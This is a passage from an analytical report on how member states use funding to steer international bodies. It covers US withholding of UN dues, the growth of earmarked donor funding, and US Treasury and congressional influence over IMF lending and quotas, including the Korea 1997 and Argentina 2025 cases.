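| First | $100 million | The UN must not infringe American sovereignty, for example by taxing Americans or forming a standing army | Met, and paid in 1999 |
| Second | $475 million, plus $107 million in forgiven debt | American share of the regular budget cut from 25 to 22 percent | Met in December 2000 |
| | | American share of peacekeeping cut to 25 percent | Not met; Congress raised its limit to 28.15 percent |
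| Third | $244 million | American share of the regular budget cut to 20 percent, with further budget and oversight reforms | 20 percent not met; Congress accepted 22 percent |

The first stage required no changes from the UN, since it was doing none of the things the law prohibited. The second required other governments to pay more, and Holbrooke spent much of 2000 persuading them. At the size of the 2026 budget, three percentage points come to about $104 million a year, which the other members now pay.

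The repayment plan resembled a contract in that each stage tied a sum of money to conditions, most of them easy to check, but Washington alone had written the terms. It asked other members for concessions in exchange for money it already owed. They agreed partly because they could meet the main demand by voting for a new scale of dues, and partly because the sum was large. Even so, Congress did not release the second payment until October 2001, about ten months after the Assembly had acted and a few weeks after the September 11 attacks.

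Congress settled for less than it had demanded, but the central concession, a 22 percent American share of the regular budget, has lasted. The peacekeeping dispute was never fully resolved. The new peacekeeping scale was supposed to lower the American share to 25 percent but did not, and American law still capped payments at that level. Congress often waived the cap until 2017. By 2025 the cap alone had produced more than $1 billion in new arrears, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026).

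Helms–Biden was also mainly a deal about who pays. It saved American taxpayers money and strengthened some oversight, but changing members' shares of the dues does not make a secretariat spend less or follow its instructions more closely. The deal is therefore weaker evidence that withholding dues corrects drift than its reputation suggests.

### Non-payment in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of American membership in international organizations, due within 180 days. The administration held back most payments to the UN system during the review. The main result, an order to leave 66 bodies, came almost a year later, in January 2026. Congress also cancelled some money it had already approved for the UN. The United States paid nothing towards the regular budget in 2025, according to *Written Testimony of Peter Yeo* (2026), a statement to Congress by the head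 of the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN. Bloomberg Government's *US Agrees to Pay Some But Not All* (2025) reported that the United States had agreed to pay $682 million of the roughly $1.4 billion it owed for peacekeeping that year.

The Congressional Research Service has published the following figures for American arrears.

| Date | Regular budget | Peacekeeping |
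|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2025 | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.04 billion | $2.25 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.31 billion | $2.95 billion |

The United States disputes part of the debt. Other members also pay late, but on a much smaller scale. In October 2026, members together owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping (Bhardwaj, 2026, *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion*). The United States accounted for about nine-tenths of the regular-budget debt.

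The UN had used up its main cash reserve by October 2025 and expected to draw next on a second reserve, then on money left over from closed war-crimes tribunals. Early in 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". In July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that cash for the regular budget would run out at the end of August unless more arrived.

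One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. If the Assembly approved $100 million and only $80 million arrived, the UN could spend only $80 million. It then had to treat the missing $20 million as a saving and credit it against members' future dues, although it had never received the money. Even members in arrears got the credit. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly suspended this practice for four years. Ramanathan told Xinhua (*UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026) that the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027, or about 13 percent of its 2026 total. Ramanathan said the change keeps the UN running, but only full payment would solve the problem.

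The United States began to pay in 2026, sending $160 million in February and telling Congress in the summer that it would pay another $850 million, including $725 million for the regular budget (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). American arrears to the regular budget fell by about $727 million between April and September, so the $725 million was almost certainly paid.

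Article 19 may explain the size of these payments. Eugene Chen estimated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, published in the newsletter casquebleu in 2025, that the United States would lose its Assembly vote in 2027 unless it paid around $1 billion. The February payment and the summer plan total $1.01 billion. At the end of September American arrears were about $4.26 billion, just below the limit of roughly $4.4 billion. That could be a coincidence, but Congress also settled in 1999 when the vote was at risk. Chen expects the United States to exceed the limit in 2027 or 2028 anyway, because staying below it requires paying about a full year's dues every year.

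### UN80: reform or shrinkage?

Guterres launched the UN80 reform programme in March 2025 to cut administrative costs, review the thousands of mandates (standing instructions from member states), and merge or reorganize UN bodies. For 2026 he proposed cutting the budget by $577 million, or 15.1 percent, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN faces $1.6 billion shortfall as budget cuts deepen*. On 30 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a smaller cut of $270 million, about 7 percent, which brought the budget to $3.45 billion. It was still the largest cut in the regular budget's history. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January.

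Guterres has proposed a 2027 budget of about $3.3 billion, 1.2 percent below the 2026 level, with more cuts and staff relocations, Global Issues reported in October (*‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*, 2026). But a State Department spokesman told IANS that the United States was seeking more than $1 billion in cuts and had identified 4,000 posts that could be cut (*US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts*, 2026).

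Some of the changes so far are real management reforms. The UN is moving to a single payroll system, pooling services such as procurement, and shifting administrative work from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Nairobi. The budget resolution also tells the internal oversight office to prioritize investigations that could lead to discipline or recover significant sums. The savings could outlast the cash crisis because reversing these changes would cost the UN money.

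The programme itself has changed much less. A body that cuts a large share of its headquarters staff but keeps nearly all its mandates will do many of the same things more slowly or badly. In March 2026 the Assembly required every new mandate to come with a statement of its cost and a timetable for review, and asked the Secretary-General to propose existing mandates for merger or termination by the end of the year. Members will still have to decide which ones to end, and they could not agree on that when they tried a similar review in 2005.

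Member states still disagree about what reform should achieve. The United States wants a smaller UN that concentrates on peace and security, while China and some developing countries say the UN80 reforms should put development first. More than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that the cuts were falling too heavily on human rights work.

Peacekeeping shows most clearly what happens when the available cash determines what the UN cuts. In October 2025 the UN cut its missions' personnel by a quarter and withdrew more than 13,000 uniformed staff. Its force in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Washington supports, fell from nearly 10,500 soldiers at the start of 2025 to just over 8,100. According to Yeo, Guterres then reported that the force would need 1,500 to 2,500 more troops to fully monitor a ceasefire under an American-led peace effort. A government choosing its priorities would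 not have cut the force at that time.

Budget cuts also do little to ease the cash shortage. Other members pay 78 percent of the regular budget, so a $270 million cut reduces what the UN can collect from them by about $211 million. If the United States pays nothing, the gap between the budget and the cash available shrinks by only $59 million, from about $818 million to $759 million. Guterres told members in December 2025 that the cash problem would persist whatever budget they approved, according to UN News' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, likewise argues that a year of cuts did not address members' failure to pay.

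So far, then, UN80 is mostly shrinkage, with some management reform. The mandate review could change that if members actually close programmes.

### A named price or an open-ended stop

The open-ended stop has been powerful. *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026), testimony to Congress by a fellow at the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, credits it with the record budget cut and the loss of 2,900 posts. That is plausible, since members had never before agreed to a regular-budget cut on this scale. But Guterres had launched UN80 early in 2025, and members may have cut the budget mainly because they could see that the money was not coming. It is hard to tell whether they were conceding to Washington or adjusting to a shortage as they ordinarily would.

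Yeo argues instead that reform goes better when the United States pays. Yeo's example is a programme to streamline support for peacekeeping missions, which reduced the cost per peacekeeper by 18 percent between 2010 and 2015, when American dues were mostly up to date. This shows that reform is possible without withholding, though not that payment caused it. Yeo also cites the fall in peacekeeping costs over the following decade, but for much of that time the United States was enforcing its 25 percent cap and building up arrears.

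The two witnesses are closer on how Washington should use the money now. Schaefer wants it to keep withholding, but to link the arrears to specific reforms and pay when the UN carries them out, because it has to be seen to negotiate in good faith. Schaefer also complains that the long review weakened American influence, since bodies that Washington meant to support could not tell whether it would stay. An organization has little reason to make a painful change if it expects the same treatment whether or not it does.

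The United States set specific terms only in April 2026, after more than a year of withholding and four months after the Assembly had adopted its record cut. It circulated nine "quick-hit" reforms that it wanted in return for more money. *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (Brunnstrom, 2026) lists among them changes to the pension system, an end to long-distance business-class travel for many staff, further cuts in senior posts, and a 10 percent reduction in old peacekeeping missions that Washington considers ineffective. Most of these are narrow enough to check, and some are within the Secretary-General's power. But Washington promised only a "significant" part of what it owed, whereas the 1999 law had attached a sum to each stage. By September it was asking for a further $1 billion in cuts.

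Some of Congress's conditions have produced nothing. The 2026 appropriations act required written agreements giving American auditors timely access to the financial data of every international body that receives American money. In June the State Department reported that it had signed none with UN bodies. The department's inspector general had already found that the bureau in charge of UN policy struggled to measure whether its management reforms were working, so the US government may not always know when the UN has met American conditions.

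Withholding tends to work when the debtor asks for something the governing body can grant by an ordinary vote, names a sum, and then pays it. The inspector general's office in 1994 and the 22 percent share in 2000 fit that description fairly well. Weighted voting did not fit it, and Congress had to accept a substitute. An open-ended halt in payments can force larger cuts, but it lets the secretariat and the other members make much of the choice about what to cut. It also gives them a reason to make the UN less vulnerable to American arrears. They took a first step in June 2026, when they stopped crediting members with money that had never arrived.

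## Earmarking money: control by individual donors

A donor can earmark money without winning a majority in the governing body, as a budget freeze requires, or breaking a treaty, as withholding dues does. Earmarked gifts now supply about 60 percent of the UN system's income, and dues supply about 20 percent.

### How an earmarked grant works

The donor and the secretariat sign a contract, often a trust fund agreement. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024) explain in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?* that the contract names the purpose of the money, sets out how the body will carry out the work, and requires reports tailored to the donor. Many of these agreements begin in talks between an agency's field staff and a donor's embassy, outside the governing body. In principal-agent terms, dues come from a collective principal, while each earmarked grant adds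 a principal with its own contract.

Separate reporting lets a donor show its parliament what its money bought. A donor cannot do that with unrestricted core funding, because all contributions go into one pool. The reports take a lot of work. In 2016 the WHO wrote 2,301 interim reports and 699 final reports for individual donors, or more than eight a day.

Agencies also charge overheads. An 8 percent charge on a $5 million grant, for example, gives the secretariat $400,000 towards its accountants, lawyers and offices and leaves $4.6 million for the project. UN reviews have warned that agencies do not recover the full cost of earmarked programmes. Core money then covers the difference, so other members pay for part of one donor's project.

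Like the WHO, UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, hires temporary staff on project money. MOPAN linked the agency's reliance on earmarked money to its heavy use of short-term appointments, and warned about lost continuity and staff burnout.

Earmarks can be loose or tight. A tight earmark pays for one project in one country. With a loose earmark, several donors might pay into a pooled fund for a broad theme such as climate change, and several agencies might draw on it. UN officials prefer loose earmarks, which leave staff some room to respond to need. At the launch of a UN financing report, Assistant Secretary-General Oscar Fernandez-Taranco urged members to move from tight earmarks to core, thematic and pooled funding, according to the UN MPTF Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times*.

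Donors have mostly chosen tight earmarks. Pooled funds shared by several agencies received 8.9 percent of earmarked development money in 2022, down from 12.3 percent a year earlier, according to the United Nations (2024). Grants for a specific programme or project are the largest source of money for the UN Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP received another $825 million in 2025 from "vertical funds" such as the Global Environment Facility. Each fund covers a single field and has its own steering committee, so UNDP's board does not set the priorities for that money either.

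### The shift away from dues

| Income measured | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WHO: dues as a share of the budget | 1990–91 | 46% |
| | 2020–21 | 16% |
| | 2026–27 (planned) | about 33% |
| Whole UN system: earmarked share of income | 2021 | 61% |
| | 2024 | about 60% |
| UN development and humanitarian work: earmarked share | 2021 | 79% |
| | 2022 | 83.5% |
| | 2023 | 81% |

The freeze on dues explains part of the WHO's shift. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham, 2024) is the source of the 2021 figure for the whole UN system. In 2024, the system received $41.4 billion in earmarked contributions, $5.3 billion in voluntary money without earmarks and $13.8 billion in dues, according to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*. *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* (Linnér and Reinsberg, 2026) is the source of the 81 percent figure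 for development and humanitarian work.

From 2015 to 2023, core contributions to the UN's development work grew by 13 percent after inflation, while earmarked contributions grew by 44 percent, according to the United Nations (2025).

*Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg, 2023) reports that the earmarked share of development bodies' resources rose from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half by 2020. The 1990 figure looks too low given the WHO's figures, although some of the WHO's voluntary money may have come without conditions. The paper attributes the growth mainly to changes after the Cold War. Donor governments disagreed more about what aid was for, and their parliaments and auditors wanted to see results. International bodies, short of money and competing with one another, were glad to set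 up trust funds.

### Graham's argument and the case for earmarks

Graham, a political scientist, dates the change much earlier and traces it to funding rules that attracted little notice at the time. The UN's founders expected members to pay for it through dues. When the UN expanded its technical assistance to poorer countries, it relied on voluntary contributions but prohibited earmarks, so the governing body still decided how to spend the money.

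In the 1960s the Netherlands, Sweden and other governments offered extra money for particular purposes, and the UN changed its rules to accept it. UNDP lifted its ban on such contributions in 1967. According to Graham, these governments wanted to help the UN do more and had no plan to weaken its governing bodies. Decades later, donors used the same rules to replace unrestricted money with earmarked money and limit what the UN did. This moved control of spending from the governing bodies to individual donors, a change members would never have voted for.

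The UN's general financial regulations had allowed gifts with a named purpose since 1950, so the ban at UNDP may have been an exception, and its removal a return to normal practice. The Soviet Union had also got around the early bans by giving money that the UN could spend only on Soviet goods and services. This makes the change look less accidental than Graham suggests. Either way, developing countries' majority in the UN's governing bodies gives them less power now that those bodies control only a small part of the money. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation cites a study that found only 12 percent of the UN development system's funding was core voluntary money subject to board oversight.

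On a rival view, donors would not have given most of this money without the earmarks. Heinzel and colleagues conclude that earmarked money mainly adds to core funding, since core funding stayed roughly stable after 1990 while earmarked funding rose. But core funding might have grown if donors had been unable to earmark.

American politics is better evidence for the rival view. When WHO members consulted on higher dues in 2021, about 90 of the 100 countries that replied in writing favoured them, but the United States withheld its support. Fletcher (2022), in *WHO Member States Fail to Agree on Raising Assessed Contributions*, explains that the US government could spread voluntary contributions across its aid agency, its Centers for Disease Control and its health department, while higher dues would have needed approval from a divided Congress.

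When governments cut contributions in 2025, they seem to have protected the money they controlled. Core contributions fell by 27 percent, while total contributions to the UN's development and humanitarian work were on course to fall by 12 percent. If core money made up a little under a fifth of the total, as it had in 2023, earmarked money would have fallen by only roughly 8 or 9 percent. But the 12 percent figure is a projection and may be too low, since the UN refugee agency alone ended the year with $1.3 billion less than in 2024.

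Graham accepts that reducing earmarks would probably mean less money for the UN. In 2018 members adopted a Funding Compact, in which donors promised to give a larger share of their funding as core funding, and agencies promised in return to become more transparent and efficient. The core share of voluntary funding then fell. Agencies complain that they made their reforms but donors did not keep their promise. Sweden and Belgium have policies to limit their own earmarking, but few other donors seem ready to give up control.

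### Does earmarking make international bodies work worse?

Principal-agent theory suggests the opposite, since tighter control should leave staff less room to shirk or pursue their own aims. Three quantitative studies have tested this, most recently *Core funding and the performance of international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2025).

| Study | Sample | Management and cost | Results achieved |
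|---|---|---|---|
| Heinzel and colleagues, on development banks | 7,571 projects of five bodies, 1990–2020 | World Bank's rating 0.06 points lower on a six-point scale; supervision about 1.5 times as expensive | No clear effect |
| Reinsberg and Siauwijaya | 64 MOPAN assessments of 32 bodies, 2009–2021 | Score falls by over a third of a standard deviation when earmarking rises by one standard deviation | No clear effect |
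| Heinzel and colleagues, on UNDP | Up to 3,590 projects in 128 countries, 2004–2020 | Projects with more core money attract less funding | Projects with more core money meet more of their objectives, and local human development is higher |

The study of development banks used the banks' own evaluations of how well their staff had designed and supervised each project to compare earmarked projects with core-funded ones in the same country, sector and year of approval. Earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower, which is only about 1 percent of the scale. In separate analyses of each bank, the effect was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. A more serious problem is the extra cost of supervision, measured in about 3,090 World Bank projects. This cost may arise partly because the Bank assigns more staff time to earmarked projects, which keeps their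 quality from falling further.

Donors might also earmark money for pet projects that would have gone badly anyway. Some types of World Bank loan attract far more earmarked money than others, so to address this problem the researchers predicted which projects would be earmarked from the share of earmarked projects among loans of the same type approved that year. They also adjusted for how well other projects of that type performed. The negative effect remained.

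Reinsberg and Siauwijaya looked at whole organizations and measured process (planning, management, relations with partners and monitoring) separately from results. The International Organization for Migration, which relies heavily on earmarked money, was among the worst performers on process but among the best on results. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, also had a large earmarked share but managed its work better than that share would predict. The estimate is rough because it rests on 64 assessments.

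The UNDP study is the only one of the three that clearly links core money to better results. But agencies do not assign core money at random, so some of the difference in results may come from where UNDP chose to spend it.

Linnér and Reinsberg conclude that, beyond a certain point, earmarking weakens institutions and makes them less effective. The evidence is stronger for the weakening than for the loss of effectiveness. Earmarking seems to make a body more expensive to run and harder to manage, but two of the three studies found no clear harm to results. Reinsberg co-wrote all three, so work by other researchers would be useful. A donor that mainly wants control might reasonably accept the extra cost.

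### What a donor gets for its money

An earmark is good at getting a particular thing done. If a donor pays for a vaccination campaign in one country, the secretariat has to run that campaign or return the money. But the effect on the body's overall programme can be smaller than the grant. Suppose an agency had planned to spend $10 million of core money on malaria and a donor gives it $10 million for malaria. The agency can move that core money elsewhere, leaving total spending on malaria unchanged. Agencies with little core money have less room to do this, so earmarks give donors more control over them.

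An earmark cannot stop work that other members are willing to fund. It also does not usually give the donor a say over who leads the body or how it hires. Earmarking is therefore a weak remedy for drift, and more useful to a government that disagrees with the majority.

Earmarking also divides the members, because each donor steers its own projects and nobody steers the work as a whole. In 2023 each of the ten largest UN development bodies got between 47 and 78 percent of its government money from five states, according to the United Nations' *SG report on the QCPR* (2025), a review of UN development work. The United States was the top donor to nine of them. Recipient countries have less say. At a June 2026 panel summarized by the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), Angela Heucher pointed to research showing that earmarking measurably weakens their ownership of the work. Members could have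 strengthened collective oversight by accepting the Secretary-General's 2017 proposal for a joint board to oversee the development agencies based in New York, but they rejected it.

Staff meanwhile spend more time raising money. Donors can take their projects to another agency, so agencies compete for them, often using core funds to do so. According to Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, this competition gives staff a reason to withhold useful information from other agencies and even from colleagues in their own. *Understanding Resourcing Trade-offs in International Organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2026) reports a survey experiment with staff at six UN bodies. Staff preferred earmarks that paid for their own area of work, but the type of earmark did not affect how much funding they thought their organization should have. A unit that receives a donor's money will probably defend the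 donor's project, even against the executive head.

For a controlling government, the biggest risk is that the secretariat finds other funders. *Paying for Multilateralism Amid Global Shocks* (Silva-Muller, Gassmann and De Franco, 2025) covers 21 organizations in Geneva, including several outside the UN. Their income from private donors, adjusted for inflation, rose from $1.3 billion in 2013 to $2.3 billion in 2023, or from 8 to 12 percent of the total. At the WHO, the Gates Foundation and Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines, were among the five largest contributors in 2018. Fletcher reports that critics complained member states had become "minority shareholders" in the organization.

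Few donors are large enough to replace a major government, though. The Gates Foundation was the only private donor among the top 15 in Geneva, and those 15 supplied more than 86 percent of all contributions. The United States alone gave about a third between 2018 and 2023. New donors also attach conditions, so a secretariat that finds one to escape another's control may still not gain independence.

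### When the money stopped in 2025 and 2026

Rich countries' aid spending fell by 23 percent in 2025, and the United States, which had effectively closed its aid agency, accounted for three-quarters of the drop. Earmarked projects stopped quickly. The FAO cut more than 100 projects that the United States had funded. The UN's reproductive health agency could pay for only 47 percent of the 3,521 midwives it had planned to support that year, and for none of the 470 planned for Sudan.

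The damage spread beyond the projects because overhead charges on them help pay for permanent staff. MOPAN's *Mapping of Multilateral Organisations' Response to the Current Funding Environment* cites one agency that said it had laid off over 30 percent of its staff because donors had cut its projects and its overhead income had shrunk too. A donor that ends its own project can therefore weaken work that other members are paying for.

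Shared functions are especially likely to be underfunded, since few donors choose to pay for them. According to the UN Sustainable Development Group (2026), the UN's resident coordinators, who lead its work in each country and try to make its agencies cooperate, needed $281.8 million in 2025 but received $236.1 million. Voluntary contributions to the coordinator system were the lowest since it began. When MOPAN asked agencies which corporate functions the cuts had hit most directly, they most often named data, monitoring and evaluation, which members need to tell whether a secretariat has drifted.

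Of the 18 agencies that answered MOPAN's survey, 16 were trying to raise more money and find new donors while aid budgets were shrinking. The OECD expected rich countries' aid to fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026. A few bodies were in a stronger position. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, raised a record $663.6 million in voluntary money in 2024, which it attributes largely to European Union donors, and UNESCO had diversified its funding before the latest American withdrawal.

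Governments made most of these cuts to save money at home or to shrink foreign aid, so the cuts are weak evidence of whether a carefully targeted threat would change a body's policy. Ending voluntary funding is easier than withholding dues, because a government that declines to renew a grant owes nothing and keeps its vote. But that government can later offer only new money in return for reforms, whereas Congress could offer to pay off old debts in 1999.

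## The IMF: how the US Treasury shapes loans and Congress bargains over capital

The International Monetary Fund lends to countries that are running out of foreign currency, on condition that they change their economic policies. Its members fund it by subscribing capital rather than through annual dues or project grants. Members that subscribe more capital get more votes, which gives rich members a formal power they lack in the UN General Assembly. The United States, the largest subscriber, uses this power through the Treasury, which tries to influence individual loans, and Congress, which decides whether the Fund may have more American capital.

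### Quotas and votes

A member's quota sets the most it must pay into the Fund and helps determine its votes and its access to loans. The Fund counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, each worth about $1.34 at the rate it used in late 2023. Members negotiate quotas with the help of a formula that weights GDP at 50 percent, openness at 30 percent, economic variability at 15 percent and currency reserves at 5 percent.

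Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal share of a small pool of basic votes. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it 3,007 votes, and basic votes raise its total to 4,459, or 0.09 percent of all votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) puts the American share at 17.42 percent of quotas and 16.49 percent of votes. The share of votes is lower because basic votes favour small members. The United States still has nearly twelve times as many votes as Ethiopia and the 16 other African countries that share its Executive Board seat combined.

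The United States can veto changes to quotas as well as amendments to the Fund's founding articles, because both need 85 percent of the votes. The countries of the European Union could also block these decisions if they voted together. Loans, however, need only a simple majority of the votes cast by the Executive Board's 25 directors, so the United States cannot approve or block a loan without allies. In October 2025 it abstained on the latest review of Ecuador's loan, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Quarterly Report to Congress on International Monetary Fund Lending*. The board still completed the review, which released a payment of $600 million.

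### How the Treasury influences a loan

The Treasury has most of its influence before the board meets. The Treasury Secretary is the American governor of the Fund and instructs the American executive director how to vote. Congress adds standing instructions, usually ordering the director to use the "voice and vote" of the United States for some purpose. The House, for example, voted 388–7 for a bill that would make the director press for more openness about China's exchange-rate policy, according to What The Vote's *To require the United States Executive Director at the International Monetary Fund*. Such laws bind the director but not the other 24 people on the board.

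A government in a currency crisis often talks to the US Treasury while it negotiates with the Fund's staff. The staff want to know early what the main shareholders will accept, partly because the board must approve the programme and a large rescue may need loans from those governments. The Treasury can also take its concerns to the Fund's management. The first deputy managing director, the Fund's second-ranking official, has been an American citizen since the Fund created the post in 1994. Dan Katz, who took up the post in October 2025, had been the Treasury Secretary's chief of staff.

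The staff and the borrower settle a loan's terms before it reaches the board. Directors can criticize the programme but seldom rewrite it, and the chair usually judges the sense of the meeting instead of counting votes. Management does not like to present a loan that will split the board, so an American objection can delay or change a programme before it gets there. If the United States then abstains, as it did with Ecuador, the Treasury may have cared too little to intervene earlier, or it may have tried and failed.

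American influence over the Fund is hard to measure. When GAO reviewed the Treasury's efforts to shape Fund policy in 2001, it found that it could not easily attribute a policy to any one member, because the board works by consensus and other governments often wanted the same thing.

### Korea in 1997

In November 1997 foreign banks were refusing to renew their short-term loans to Korean banks, and Korea's central bank was running out of dollars. Korea asked the IMF for help on 21 November, and an IMF team under Hubert Neiss was negotiating in Seoul within days. David Lipton, a senior US Treasury official, flew in and stayed at the same hotel. The journalist Paul Blustein describes in *The Chastening* (2001) how Lipton pressed for a tougher programme during the talks.

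On 4 December the board approved a $21 billion loan, then the largest in the Fund's history. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank also promised money, and the United States, Japan and other governments offered a reserve of about $20 billion, bringing the advertised total to roughly $55 billion.

Much of the programme was standard for the Fund, including higher interest rates, a tighter budget and the closure of failing banks. Less usually, Korea also agreed to raise the ceiling on foreign ownership of its listed companies from 26 to 50 percent by the end of the year, to let foreign banks set up subsidiaries, and to draw up a timetable for ending an import scheme that kept out many Japanese goods. The United States and Japan had wanted changes like these for years. In *Refocusing the IMF* (1998), the economist Martin Feldstein argued that Korea did not need these changes to regain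 access to credit, and that the Fund should not use a crisis to settle questions that belonged to a country's own political system.

The case against the Treasury is weaker on finance than on trade. Korea's badly supervised banks were central to the crisis, and some Korean officials were already trying to reform them, so IMF staff might well have asked for financial reforms without prompting from the Treasury. It is harder to see how letting in more Japanese goods would have helped a country that was short of foreign currency.

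The first programme failed to stop the run. The Treasury wanted to hold back the governments' $20 billion as a second line of defence. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded in *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises* (2003) that doubt about whether Korea could ever use this money had hurt confidence. By late December Korea was days from default. American officials worried about the world's banks and about a collapse in an ally where the United States kept some 37,000 troops. On Christmas Eve the IMF and the main governments announced that they would speed up $10 billion in support in return for faster reforms. Meanwhile, finance ministries and central banks in the creditor countries pressed their commercial banks to keep lending to Korea.

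The banks' agreement ended the panic, and the Fund could not have obtained it alone. Washington used its access to add its own trade and investment demands, but that access also made the rescue work.

### Argentina in 2025

Argentina was already the Fund's largest debtor when its president, Javier Milei, an ally of Donald Trump, asked for another loan. At the end of March 2025 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said it would be reasonable for Argentina to receive 40 percent of the money at once. On 11 April the board approved $20 billion over four years and released $12 billion of it, or 60 percent, immediately. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent visited Buenos Aires three days later to show American support.

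That sequence suggests American influence but does not establish it. In 2024 Argentina had run its first budget surplus in more than a decade, and it needed reserves quickly because it was about to loosen its currency controls. Fund staff could have recommended a large first payment on economic grounds alone. But the Fund was lending more to a country that had repeatedly failed to complete its programmes, and Argentina soon missed the new programme's first target for building up reserves. The board waived the target in July and paid out another $2 billion.

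The United States did not get everything it wanted. Trump's envoy for Latin America, Mauricio Claver-Carone, had said that an IMF deal should not prolong Argentina's currency swap with China, an arrangement to exchange pesos for Chinese currency. Argentina renewed $5 billion of that swap the day before the IMF's board met, and the loan went ahead.

When the peso came under pressure again that autumn, shortly before elections to Argentina's congress, the Treasury used American money instead. It bought pesos and agreed a $20 billion currency swap, and Trump said that American generosity would depend on how Milei's side did in the vote. A government can attach such a condition to its own money, but it would have been very hard to get the Fund's board to adopt it. Together, the two episodes give some idea of how far a major shareholder can push the Fund.

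### What the statistics show

Case histories tend to cover the loans that powerful governments cared about most, so several political scientists and economists have looked for American influence across large numbers of loans.

Strom Thacker's *The High Politics of IMF Lending* (1999) studied 87 developing countries from 1985 to 1994. It estimated a country's chance of receiving a loan in a given year from its economic condition and how often it voted with the United States on UN resolutions that Washington considered important. Countries that were moving towards the American position were more likely to get a loan. Already being close to that position mattered less, which would make sense if the United States was using loans to win governments over. The end of the Cold War did not reduce the effect. But governments that change their foreign policy are often new, and new governments also tend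 to start economic reforms and ask for IMF programmes. This could also explain the pattern, and Thacker's economic controls can only partly rule it out.

Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a cleaner test in the UN Security Council, where ten of the fifteen seats go to temporary members elected for two years. Regional groups often fill these seats by rotation, so the timing of a country's increased usefulness to the great powers has little to do with its economy. *Global Horse Trading* (2009), which covers 191 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that temporary members were more likely to be in an IMF programme, although their loans were no larger. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), which covers up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, found that loans to Council members had about 30 percent fewer conditions.

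This is the strongest evidence that politics affects lending, because the Fund's economists have no technical reason to go easier on a country for sitting on the Security Council. It does not show which shareholder is responsible, since France, Britain, Japan and Germany may want a Council member's vote as much as the United States does. A count of conditions also gives a minor reporting requirement the same weight as a painful budget cut.

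Randall Stone's *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) uses monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to study how long the Fund suspended payments to governments that had broken their loan conditions. The Fund resumed payments sooner to governments with powerful allies, as measured by foreign aid, ties to a former colonial power or voting in the UN. Stone concluded that loan conditions often failed because donor governments would not let the Fund enforce them. The Fund's staff seem to have wanted to enforce the conditions in these cases.

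In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Stone explains why other members put up with this. The Fund follows its formal rules most of the time, which gives smaller members a real say and makes membership worthwhile. When the United States has an urgent interest at stake, it overrides the rules informally through staff and management. The other members tolerate these exceptions because they want the United States to stay involved, but would stop if exceptions became routine. The theory fits Korea well but is harder to test, because an analyst who sees no American intervention can always conclude that the stakes were too low.

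Large shareholders other than the United States also matter. In *Master or Servant?* (2010), Mark Copelovitch analysed 197 loans to 47 countries from 1984 to 2003, focusing on the five largest shareholders then (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France). How much their banks had lent to a borrower, and how evenly that exposure was spread among the five, helped explain the size of its IMF loan and the number of conditions attached. When the five had different amounts at stake, they sometimes traded favours, and sometimes their disagreement left IMF staff freer to decide. Bank lending is only a proxy for what governments wanted, though, and the US Treasury may have had security reasons for supporting a loan in which no bank had a stake.

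*Congressional Politics of Financing the International Monetary Fund* (2006), by J. Lawrence Broz and Michael Brewster Hawes, examines votes in the US House of Representatives on the IMF quota increases of 1983 and 1998. Members who had received more campaign money from large international banks were more likely to vote for the increases, as were those whose districts had more highly skilled workers. The contributions may not have changed any votes, since banks may have given to politicians who already agreed with them. Still, the study is a reason not to treat the United States as a shareholder with a single aim.

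### The 1998 increase and the Meltzer Commission

The Treasury can vote for a quota increase at the Fund, but under American law the United States needs specific authorization from Congress to accept its own increase (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Because the United States holds more than 15 percent of quotas, this requirement also gives Congress leverage over other members' increases.

| Review | Increase in total quotas | Governors approved | Congress approved |
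|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh | 45% | January 1998 | October 1998 |
| Fourteenth | 100% | December 2010 | December 2015 |
| Sixteenth | 50% | December 2023 | Still waiting in October 2026 |

The Asian crisis had drained the Fund by 1998, and the Clinton administration asked Congress for about $18 billion, made up of $14.5 billion for the quota and $3.4 billion for a new emergency credit line. House Republicans held up the request for months. Some thought rescues encouraged reckless lending, and others thought the Fund was secretive and gave bad advice.

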